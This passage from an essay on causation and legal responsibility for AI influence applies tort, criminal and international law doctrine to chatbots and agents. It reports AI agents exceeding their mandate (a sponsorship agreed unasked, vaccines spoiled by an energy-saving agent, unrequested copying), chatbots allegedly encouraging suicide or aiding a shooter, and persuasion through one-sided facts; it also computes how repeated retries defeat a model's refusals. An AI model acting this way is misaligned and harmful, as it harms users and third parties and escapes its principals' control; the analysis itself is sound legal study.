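If everyone moved 13 points, the AI would have had a modest effect on each person, but if 13 people moved the full distance, it would have completely reversed their opinions and had no effect on anyone else's.

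Before-and-after ratings cannot show whether persuasion changed a particular person's rating, because it might have changed anyway. The comparison group shows only how much ratings change on average without persuasion.

The results for people who began as opponents have the same limitation. Of those who talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting the position, compared with about 31.5% of those who talked to human persuaders, a difference of 16.5 percentage points. These averages alone don't show what share of opponents the AI would win over but a human would not. That share could be anywhere from 16.5%, if the AI would win over everyone a human would, to 48%, if the AI and humans would win over entirely different people.

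The AI failed to win over 52% of opponents, so if we know nothing else about an opponent, failure is slightly more likely than success. Knowing more about the person could improve the prediction. For example, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agreed had less room to move.

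The company can more easily study one manager, because the manager makes the same kind of decision many times. It could randomize the assistant's recommendations on 200 contracts and compare the manager's approval rates for each type of recommendation. This would show how much the assistant sways the manager on average, but not whether it decided the outcome of any particular contract. Repeating a test on one person's opinion about a policy is harder, because the first conversation may change how the person responds to the second. A 1-point shift could swing a close election even if the AI had little control over any one voter.

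One can also ask people how controlled they feel, and *The concept of voluntary consent* recommends a questionnaire for this. The answers could reveal pressure that would not show up as a change in ratings. But someone who believes a lie may feel entirely in control, so this method is better suited to detecting threats and nagging than deception.

### An honest warning that nearly everyone accepts

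Suppose a navigation assistant tells 100 drivers that the bridge ahead has collapsed and shows them a live picture. Ninety-eight turn round, though all would have driven on without the warning. The warning has a far larger effect than any conversation in the experiments, and it would work in almost any weather or traffic. Yet the drivers seem to have decided for themselves, and courts often treat such a free, informed decision as the person's own.

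Saghai replies to such cases that we may call a good argument "irresistible" because there is no good reason to reject it, but that does not mean it puts irresistible pressure on anyone. For example, a driver who wanted to look at the broken bridge could easily drive on.

This reply works less well if the outcome is what the drivers believe. Once they have seen the picture, they can't easily keep believing the bridge is standing. If any influence that is hard to resist counted as control, showing them an honest picture would control their belief. Saghai avoids this result by treating rational persuasion as a separate category, which is non-controlling because people can evaluate the reasons for themselves. So for honest arguments, whether people can evaluate the reasons matters more than how easily they can resist the conclusion.

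One way to test that ability is to see what happens when the claim is false. Suppose the bridge is standing and the assistant sends a faked picture of a collapse. If 98 drivers turn round again, the assistant can turn drivers back whether or not the bridge is standing. It then has considerable control over them even when it tells the truth. But if the drivers can see the bridge from the next bend and only five turn round, their choice depends mostly on the state of the bridge. Researchers could make the same comparison with chatbots by measuring how much more persuasive true claims are than false ones.

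This comparison would miss an AI that misleads people with carefully chosen facts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of stopping someone from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Researchers could detect this by having the AI use only true statements to argue for a policy with half the participants and against it with the other half. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second then supported the policy, the AI's choice of facts would largely determine what people concluded. Faden and Beauchamp could still say that persuasion never controls people, but only if they counted such a one-sided choice of facts as manipulation.

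## A later human choice in tort and criminal law

Suppose an AI assistant gives a manager an accurate report on a supplier. The manager thinks it over and signs a contract, and the company loses money. If the manager would not have signed without the report, the report is a but-for cause of the loss. A court might still hold that only the manager caused the loss, because the manager was free to refuse. On this view, an AI does not control an outcome if a person freely decides, after the AI has acted, whether it happens.

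Lawyers call a later decision an intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*, if it ends the earlier actor's causal responsibility. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the most influential account of when this happens.

### Causing harm, giving a reason and giving an opportunity

Judges often say that causation is a matter of common sense, and Hart and Honoré tried to work out the principles behind it. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) names the two main ones. Under the abnormality principle, people treat whatever departs from the normal course of events as the cause. They blame a fire on a short circuit rather than on the oxygen in the air, unless the fire broke out in a laboratory that normally keeps oxygen out. Under the choice principle, people give special weight to a free and deliberate human act, even if that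 act was likely.

Hart and Honoré distinguished three ways in which someone can be connected with a harm:

- Causing it: a person interferes with the normal course of events and the harm follows, as when someone drops a lit cigarette and a forest burns.
- Giving another person a reason to do it, for instance by threatening, bribing, persuading or advising them.
- Giving another person the opportunity to do it, as when someone leaves a house unlocked and a thief walks in.

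One person gives another a reason, in this sense, only if the second person understands what the first said or did, treats it as at least part of the reason for acting, and decides to act only afterwards. Unless the first person was merely giving advice, he must also have intended the second to act that way. The assistant's report gives the manager a reason to sign. If the assistant had instead left the payment system open and an employee had stolen from it, the assistant would have given the employee an opportunity.

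Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second person meant to exploit the situation and the two were not acting together. The first person may still be guilty as an accessory. The rule does not protect someone who works through an innocent agent, such as a deceived person or a young child.

The size of the influence does not matter under this rule. Suppose accurate advice raises a manager's approval rate from 20% to 90%. Each approval is still free, deliberate and informed, so the manager alone caused what followed. If a lie raises the rate only from 20% to 25%, the extra approvals are uninformed, and the liar remains responsible for them.

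### A syringe, a human shield and a phone call

In 1996 Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who wanted something to help him sleep. Bosque injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter and of supplying the drug, but the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), Lord Bingham relied on Hart and Honoré and on the legal scholar Glanville Williams for the principle that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions. Bosque had chosen to inject the heroin, so Kennedy had not caused him to take it. The Lords recognised exceptions for young or vulnerable people and for those acting under duress or by mistake.

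*R v Pagett* (1983) reached the opposite result. David Pagett held a 16-year-old girl in front of him as a shield and fired a shotgun at police officers who had come to arrest him. They fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Again drawing on Hart and Honoré, it reasoned that officers who shoot in reasonable self-defence and in the course of their duty are not acting voluntarily in the relevant sense. But *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that the shot was voluntary and blameworthy enough to support a civil claim for negligence. That is hard to reconcile with the court's reasoning.

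In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts case, the pressure came entirely from words. Michelle Carter, who was 17, had urged her boyfriend Conrad Roy in many texts to kill himself. In July 2014 he began an attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. By her later account to a friend, she told him over the phone to get back in. He did, and he died. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter for telling Roy to get back in and then doing nothing to get help. The judge did not base the conviction on the earlier messages, because Roy had interrupted the attempt himself by getting out. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, finding that her pressure had overcome Roy's will.

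Roy's death, like Bosque's, resulted from his own act. The courts treated the two cases differently because Kennedy had put no pressure on Bosque, whereas Carter had pressured a vulnerable 18-year-old when he was trying to stop. The result therefore depends on how easily Roy could have resisted, which nobody could measure afterwards.

### When the later act is the risk

Tort law often holds people liable for harm that someone else freely chose to do. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in an English house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for it, even though the thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, because the risk of theft was what made leaving the door unlocked careless.

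The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, contains the same principle. If a defendant's conduct is negligent because a third person might act in a certain way, the defendant remains liable when that person does so, even if the act is a crime. Similarly, the prison officers in the Dorset Yacht case could owe the yacht's owners a duty because escaping offenders were likely to take or damage a boat.

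The later act can also be the victim's own. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in a London cell. A doctor had found no mental illness. The House of Lords held the police liable because a duty to prevent suicide would be pointless if the suicide always ended their responsibility. It halved the damages to reflect the prisoner's part in his death.

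*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) applied similar reasoning to a broadcaster. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him in separate cars and forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The station argued that the teenagers had chosen to drive recklessly. The Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest.

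However, American courts have often treated suicide as an intervening act when the defendant was merely negligent. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a suicide ends a negligent defendant's responsibility if the person who died understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but not if the negligence caused a mental illness that made the impulse uncontrollable. The court left more room for liability where the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress.

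### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the service, and Google. She alleged her son had become addicted to the service and fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*.

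In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go forward. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the service and were in a position to control that risk. The failure-to-warn claim depended on a but-for argument, in which Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the dangers. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

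A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so this ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the ruling is dangerous for the AI industry and expected several of its conclusions to look different once the court had evidence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached that stage, so no court decided whether Setzer's own act had ended the companies' responsibility.

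### The suicide cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that November that the chatbot had not caused his death. Its filing stated that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*). The company also pointed to his misuse of the platform (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

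These arguments concern different parts of causation. Raine's history of suicidal thoughts suggests that he might have died even without ChatGPT, in which case the but-for test would fail. But a history of risk does not settle this, just as the man weakened by several diseases might have lived if nobody had poisoned him. The directions to seek help and the alleged misuse suggest that his death was his own choice, made after ChatGPT had given him reasons against it.

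Hart and Honoré's rule may help OpenAI less than it first seems to. Even in Kennedy, where the Lords applied the rule strictly, it covered informed adults of sound mind, and Raine was a child. His parents could also argue, as in Reeves, that the design was careless precisely because a suicidal user might harm himself. They would then need to show that OpenAI had a duty to guard against that risk, which is harder to establish for a company with very many users than for police officers watching one cell.

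The Superior Court of California (2026) has grouped the Raine case with others under one judge. The group had twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that the claimants' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more.

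By 1 December the number was 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest, which Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in October, concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas without prompting and romanticised death. It also alleges that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation or alert anyone when Habib expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

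In Hart and Honoré's terms, the Habib suit mainly alleges that ChatGPT gave a boy reasons for acting. The claim about failing to alert anyone depends instead on what someone else would have done after an alert.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court disagrees, the families may be able to win some claims without proving that the company was careless, but they will still have to prove causation. Reports up to 1 December 2026 mention no ruling on whether ChatGPT legally caused any of the deaths.

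### Violence against other people

In other suits, the chatbot's user harmed someone else. One concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit, as the Daily Journal reports in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. OpenAI had argued that the federal court should defer to a similar case in state court. The judge disagreed, partly because the two cases alleged different harms, and he did not decide causation.

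Seven other suits concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families allege that OpenAI gave the shooter a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT and did not report her to the authorities after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning".

The claim about reporting depends on a separate but-for question, which is whether the authorities would have stopped the shooting if OpenAI had told them. A 60% chance would be enough for a civil claim under the ordinary standard, but not for a criminal conviction. In *R v Broughton* (2020), an English court quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had failed to get effective help for his girlfriend after she took drugs he had brought to a festival. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%, and the court held that this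 left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway.

OpenAI also faces suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) describes one by a survivor, Reese Gourley. In another, a widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, while the motion was pending, the widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

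OpenAI's two arguments, about foreseeability and duty, could defeat the claim even if ChatGPT's answers made a difference to the attack. Because the gunman himself chose to attack, the widow probably has to show that such an attack was one of the risks that made OpenAI's conduct careless. The Tumbler Ridge families may find this easier to show if they can prove that the company knew about the flagged account. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence claims of this kind will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

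Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026), and has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A prosecutor who accused OpenAI of causing the deaths would have to explain why the gunman's choice did not end the company's responsibility. Charging OpenAI as an accessory would avoid that difficulty, but would usually require proof that it meant to help the gunman.

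### The rule in Anthropic's constitution

AI developers also have to decide, before anyone has been harmed, how much a later human choice should matter to a model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. It asks Claude to hold direct harms to a higher standard than harms that happen through the free actions of a third party. By this standard, it would be worse for Claude to break into a computer system itself than to explain a security flaw to someone who later used the explanation to break in.

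Under the constitution, Claude weighs the third party's choice alongside other considerations, including how likely and how severe the harm is and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. If a million people ask the same question and one of them would use the answer to kill 1,000 people, answering everyone would lead to 1,000 deaths.

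Under the rule in Kennedy, the killer's free choice would mean that the model did not cause those deaths. The constitution is closer to the approach in Stansbie, because it still treats a foreseeable free choice as a reason for care.

### Glanville Williams and his critics

In his 1989 article *Finis for Novus Actus?*, Williams defended the strict rule, arguing that only the last person to make a free choice, together with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. He accepted that human behaviour has causes that scientists can study, but his claim was about responsibility. He criticised courts that did not follow the rule.

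*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the rule does not explain what courts do. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a woman jumped from a moving car to escape a man's sexual advances. The court held that he had caused her injuries because her reaction was foreseeable, and would have decided otherwise only if she had done something "daft". Yet in *R v Blaue* (1975), a stabbed woman's considered, religious refusal of a blood transfusion did not end her attacker's responsibility for her death. If free and deliberate choices break the chain, her refusal should have had a stronger claim to do so than a panicked leap. The article also finds it odd that courts treat Bosque's choice as the model of a free one, since philosophers often use a drug addict reaching for the next dose as an example of someone who is not free.

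In the even harder case of *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman threw acid over her former partner while he slept. He survived with terrible injuries and constant pain. After doctors had ruled out any improvement, he asked for and received euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. The trial judge ruled that his choice and the doctors' act prevented a murder conviction. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the question to a jury, which did not convict her of murder.

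The philosopher Joel Feinberg had proposed a different test in reply to Hart and Honoré. The more expectable a later act is, the less likely it is to end the earlier person's responsibility, whether or not the act is voluntary. Feinberg also argued that if a slight stimulus was enough to prompt the later act, the act is mostly the later person's own. In the Wallace case the man had clung to life through months of suffering, so *Novus Actus and Beyond* concludes that his death was at least as much his attacker's doing as his own.

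Both of Feinberg's considerations are matters of degree, so they suit measurements of influence better than Williams's rule does. But they can conflict. Someone who has asked for heroin is very likely to inject it, which counts against Kennedy, but he needs hardly any encouragement, which counts in Kennedy's favour. They also conflict in the case of the manager who approves 90% of contracts after favourable advice and 85% with none. Approval is to be expected, but the advice encourages it only slightly. Feinberg leaves such conflicts to judgment.

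An earlier actor's intentions matter too. In *R v Field* (2021), Field secretly drugged his victim for months to make him think he was losing his mind, then encouraged him to drink a large amount of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The whisky and a sedative together did kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction because the victim's decision to drink was uninformed, as he did not know what Field intended. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the victim knew he was drinking whisky. It would instead base the conviction on the long campaign of manipulation and on Field's aim. By contrast, a nephew who suggests a cruise in the hope that his uncle's ship will sink is not really carrying out a plan to kill him, even if the ship does sink.

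If a hidden purpose makes a decision uninformed, as the court reasoned, then customers might not have made an informed choice when a chatbot was secretly trying to sell them something, even if everything it told them was true. Under the article's reasoning, what the chatbot did over the whole conversation would matter more, as would whether it exploited a weakness it had detected in the customer.

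### Moral judgments presented as causal ones

In *R v Hughes* (2013), Hughes, who was uninsured and had no full licence, was driving carefully when a car swerved onto his side of the road and hit him. The other driver, who was overtired and had taken heroin, died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while unlicensed and uninsured, an offence defined without reference to bad driving. The Court of Appeal thought he had caused the death, since the collision would not have happened if he had not been on the road. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "some element of fault" in his driving had to have contributed to the death.

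Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, thinks the Supreme Court was straining to avoid an unfair conviction. If causation already includes fault, justifying someone's liability by saying that they caused the harm is circular. Judges could drop the word "cause" and state their moral reasons openly.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* gives the Supreme Court a better argument. Parliament requires licences and insurance because unlicensed and uninsured drivers tend to be more dangerous, and that extra danger played no part in this collision. On this reading, the court required the harm to come from the kind of risk the law was meant to prevent, much as in tort. Causation still depends on the law's purpose, but not simply on whether the judges think the defendant is a bad person.

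Simester proposes separating the parts of causation that depend on moral judgment from those that do not. In *R v Smith* (1959), a stabbed soldier died after bad medical treatment, but blood loss from the wound was still part of the physical explanation of his death. The man who stabbed him was therefore a direct cause, regardless of any moral judgment about him or the doctors. In *R v Jordan* (1956), another stabbing victim's wound had largely healed when the wrong treatment killed him, so the stabbing was no longer a direct cause. Simester calls causation indirect when separate chains of events meet, and the question of intervening acts arises in these cases. He accepts that moral arguments help decide them, and that tort and criminal law may legitimately decide them differently.

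Simester's account keeps a physical core of causation but does little to settle the chatbot cases. A chatbot's words usually do harm only through what a person decides to do, so they would presumably fall in the part of the account where moral arguments matter.

### Evidence from psychology

Jane Stapleton has called judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan". She and many other legal scholars think that policy decides these cases. Summers replies that these appeals may have real content. Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk about causes, but Summers uses experiments instead. He concludes that both the abnormality principle and the choice principle have good empirical support.

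In one such experiment, by the psychologists David Lagnado and Shelley Channon (2008), people read about sequences of events that ended badly and rated how far each event had caused the result. They gave higher ratings to intentional acts than to unintentional acts or physical events. This supports the idea that people treat deliberate choices as special and makes it less likely that judges invented the distinction to disguise policy. But participants also rated intentional acts as more blameworthy, so blame may have influenced their judgments about causes. If so, a judge who follows common sense could be making a moral judgment without realising it.

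Summers also defends only part of Hart and Honoré's theory, their central idea of causing something. He leaves aside giving people reasons and opportunities, which is what a chatbot usually does.

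## Acting through someone else: innocent agents and control over the crime

Hart and Honoré's rule about later choices does not protect someone who works through an innocent agent. A man might poison a drink and ask a waiter who knows nothing about the poison to take it to a guest. The waiter chooses to carry the drink, but if the guest dies, criminal law treats the man as the killer, just as if he had served it himself.

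Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws, makes a person accountable for someone else's conduct if he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it and has the state of mind that the crime requires. An irresponsible person might be a young child or someone with a severe mental illness. Theft requires an intent to steal, so a traveller who mistakes a suitcase for his own and sends a porter to fetch it has not stolen it.

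The rule does not require much control over how the crime happens. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although her plan had failed and she could hardly have caused the death that way again. Shepherd would probably say she did not exercise control over the baby's death, just as Jones did not control the death of the man trampled by pigs.

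### Roxin's three forms of control

Innocent agency does not cover a gang leader who sends a willing gunman to kill someone, because the gunman is guilty too. Many legal systems would treat the leader as an accessory, even if he chose the victim, the time and the method.

In the 1960s Claus Roxin, who also defended convicting people for increasing a risk, proposed a different way to identify principals. On his theory, a principal is someone who controls the crime, and an accessory contributes to it without controlling it. Morrison (2021), in *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison on Mr Ntaganda's appeal*, sets out the three forms this control can take:

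- Direct: the person carries out the criminal act.
- Indirect: the person carries it out through someone else, by dominating that person's will or by controlling an organisation.
- Joint: the person carries it out together with others. In later case law, this means sharing a plan with them and making an essential contribution.

Someone can dominate another person's will by coercion or by exploiting a mistake. In a case that West Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1988, a man and a woman had convinced a gullible police officer that a demon called the Cat King would kill millions of people unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He knew that he would be killing her, but they assured him that the ban on murder did not apply. He stabbed her, but she survived. The court held him guilty of attempted murder because he could have realised that killing her would be wrong. It also held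 the pair guilty as principals who had acted through him. One person can therefore control a crime even when the person who carries it out is also responsible for it.

Roxin's best-known argument concerns organisations. Suppose a leader orders a killing, and each subordinate has a 20% chance of refusing. If only one subordinate is available, the order succeeds 80% of the time. If three others can step in and each decides independently, all four refuse only 0.16% of the time, so the order succeeds 99.84% of the time. The leader does not have to deceive or threaten anyone, because if one subordinate refuses, another can carry out the order.

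This is robust control over an outcome without control over any particular person. The subordinate who fires the shot is probably not a but-for cause of the death, because a colleague would have taken his place. Roxin would still count him as a principal because he controls his own act.

Roxin required such an organisation to have a tight hierarchy and many interchangeable members, and to operate outside the law. Half a dozen criminals who choose a leader would not qualify, because their group depends on personal relationships.

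### Lubanga and Katanga

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Article 25 of its Statute covers anyone who commits a crime alone, jointly with another person, or through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The last form is wider than innocent agency because it also applies when the other person is criminally responsible.

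In its first trial, the court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, in March 2012 of recruiting children under 15 and using them as soldiers. Judge Adrian Fulford, in a separate opinion (International Criminal Court, 2012), explained why the pre-trial judges had adopted the control theory. They wanted to distinguish principals from accessories, and to count as principals people who were far from the scene but could decide whether and how the crime took place. The majority of the trial judges endorsed the theory, while Fulford rejected it but agreed with the verdict.

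Nine months later the court acquitted another Congolese militia leader, Mathieu Ngudjolo. Van den Wyngaert (2012) sided with Fulford in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert*. She objected that a court for the whole world should not import a German doctrine, and that nobody could have guessed from the Statute's wording that it contained one. Both judges also doubted that principals are always more to blame than accessories. Van den Wyngaert compared a foot soldier who takes part in a massacre with a general who assists it, and saw no reason to think the soldier must be more to blame.

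The trial judges in the case of Germain Katanga kept the control theory anyway. In the International Criminal Court's *Jugement rendu en application de l'article 74 du Statut* (2014), they rejected two other ways to identify a principal. Requiring the person to physically carry out the act would exclude crimes committed through others, which the Statute expressly includes. Requiring only a contribution and an intention to commit the crime would not separate principals from accessories, because some accessories must also have that intention.

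According to the judgment, an indirect principal has the power to decide whether and how the crime will be committed, and knows the facts that give him this power. An instigator only prompts or encourages someone else's decision. This is very close to a general distinction between control and influence. The power to decide whether a crime happens includes the power to prevent it, so an indirect principal seems to need something like the two-way power in Garrabrant's definition.

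Prosecutors accused Katanga of controlling a militia that attacked the village of Bogoro in February 2003. The militia had thousands of fighters, a central supply of weapons and several camps with their own commanders. But the evidence did not show exactly what authority those commanders had over their men, and the judges did not find that Katanga controlled an organisation that carried out orders almost automatically. They convicted him as an accessory to murder and other crimes, but acquitted him of rape, sexual slavery and using child soldiers. Van den Wyngaert dissented, as the International Criminal Court (2014) noted in its decision on Katanga's sentence.

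The judges did agree with her that calling someone an accessory does not settle how much blame or punishment they deserve. An instigator may receive the same sentence as the person who commits the crime. So even in a court that uses control to classify offenders, someone who only influenced a crime can be as blameworthy as someone who controlled it.

### Essential contributions and the but-for test

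Joint principals can share control of a crime without controlling one another. In the pre-trial judges' version of the theory, the crime must be one that would not have happened without each person's part in the shared plan (the but-for test), so each has the power to prevent it by not doing their part.

Suppose Dana and Eli rob a warehouse. Dana disables the alarm, which nobody else can do, and Eli carries out the goods, which are too heavy for Dana. Both contributions are essential, so either of them could have prevented the robbery by staying at home. But neither could have guaranteed it, since the other might not have come, so they control the robbery only together. In the theory, "control" therefore refers both to the power to prevent the crime, which a joint principal needs, and to the power to decide whether it happens, which an indirect principal needs.

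Suppose a third robber, Farah, joins them and could have disabled the alarm if Dana had not. Dana's contribution is no longer essential, although she does the same thing as before. The court's appeal judges have a broader test that may avoid this result. A contribution is essential if, without it, the crime would have been impossible or would have happened "in a significantly different way". If Farah would have needed an hour longer and the robbers would have left with half the goods, Dana's contribution might still be essential. But someone has to decide which differences are significant, and if even small ones count, almost every contribution becomes essential.

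Fulford thought the requirement forced judges to speculate about what would have happened without the accused. He proposed asking only for a causal link between the person's contribution and the crime. Van den Wyngaert agreed about the speculation but thought a causal link was too broad, because it could cover people far removed from the crime. She proposed requiring a direct contribution, meaning one with an immediate effect on how the crime is carried out. Under this test, buying a gun does not count as part of a killing, even if the killer could not have managed without it, but planning an air raid can count as part of the raid, because a squadron cannot carry one out without a plan.

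Her test deals well with Dana, who contributes directly whether or not Farah is there. It would also distinguish an AI agent that transfers stolen money from one that only finds the password. However, she accepted that nobody can define "direct" in the abstract, so judges would have to decide case by case what counts as direct.

In 2021 Morrison raised a further problem in the appeal of Bosco Ntaganda, a senior commander in another Congolese armed group. Roxin's theory relies on subordinates being replaceable, but commanders usually are too. If Ntaganda had withdrawn, the organisation would probably have carried on without him. So the same replaceability that gives the person at the top control over the crimes makes it hard to show that anyone below, including a senior commander, made an essential contribution. Roxin answers that people are not excused just because somebody else would have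 taken their place. Morrison accepts this, but thinks there is then no point in asking what would have happened without them.

He agreed that Ntaganda was guilty, but concluded that the Statute gives no basis for the theory that people can jointly control crimes through an organisation. He also thought the trial judges had stretched the theory's terms to fit the facts. Ntaganda's superior had commanded one of the two main operations, but the trial judges found Ntaganda's contribution essential. Ntaganda had helped build up the army and had devised an earlier attack that made this operation possible.

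The judges also found that he controlled crimes by civilians who joined his soldiers in killing and looting in the town of Mongbwalu. One witness described these civilians as very badly organised. The same judges found that the armed group ordered an end to the killing and looting several days after taking the town, but that both continued. Morrison could not see how the civilians' own will had become irrelevant. An order to stop that has no effect is strong evidence that whoever gave it lacks the power to decide whether the crimes happen, even if the same people had earlier obeyed orders to attack.

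### A person acting through an AI

A user who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account is in much the same position as the man with the poisoned drink. The Model Penal Code's rule requires an innocent person, and an AI system is not legally a person. But a court hardly needs the rule, because it can treat the user as a thief who used the agent as a tool.

Roxin's point about replaceable subordinates can also apply to AI. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to write a particular kind of malicious program, and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of getting the program at least once, so no single refusal gives the model much power to prevent the outcome. If the developer closes the account after three refusals, the user's chance falls to about 14%.

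The harder cases begin with a harmless request. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for this, and nobody can sue or prosecute the agents because they are not legal persons. It would also be difficult to treat the user as an accessory in criminal law, because an accessory normally needs a guilty principal.

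California limits how defendants can use this gap in civil cases. Under AB 316, passed in 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim simply by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut a warehouse's electricity bill, and the agent switches off a refrigerator full of a customer's vaccines. The company cannot escape liability just because the agent acted autonomously. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the shutdown, that something else spoiled the vaccines, or that another person was partly at fault.

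The law therefore treats an AI's choice differently from a human's. If a warehouse worker had deliberately destroyed the vaccines, his free choice might have ended the responsibility of whoever left the refrigerator unlocked, but an AI's choice cannot end that responsibility by itself. AB 316 still does not make the company responsible for everything its agent does, and it does not settle how to divide liability between the company and the developer.

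### Two proposals for dividing liability

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing liability according to how the human and the AI worked together:

| Type of interaction | Who decides | Existing law that Yao would adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The human directs each step | Defective products and failure to warn |
| AI follows human instructions | The human sets the goal and the AI chooses the steps | Control over independent contractors |
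| Human follows AI advice | The AI recommends and the human carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The AI departs from the plan without checking with the human | Employees who go off on business of their own, and strict product liability |

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao's crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman and the agent shared or a step the agent chose without consulting him. The main evidence would be the log of what Heyneman asked for and what the agent did.

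A log can show what a user authorised, which is not quite the same as what he controlled. Heyneman could not stop the deal while he was asleep, but he could have prevented it by setting a spending limit beforehand. The log might not show that he had that option. Yao also proposes duties for developers, including making agents check the limits of their instructions and keep records that investigators can use. An agent that had to confirm any large payment with Heyneman would have let him veto the deal before it went through.

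Mukherjee and Chang start from the AI's characteristics. Under their proposal, which they call operational agency, a court would examine three things:

- how far the system pursues goals, as a substitute for intent
- how well it predicts consequences, as a substitute for foresight
- what safeguards it has, as a substitute for reasonable care.

The court would then place these findings in a causal graph that connects the system with its developers, the companies that adapted or deployed it, and its users. The aim is to trace the harm back to human choices without making the AI a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang draw partly on the doctrine of innocent agency, which also looks past the person who acted to someone behind them.

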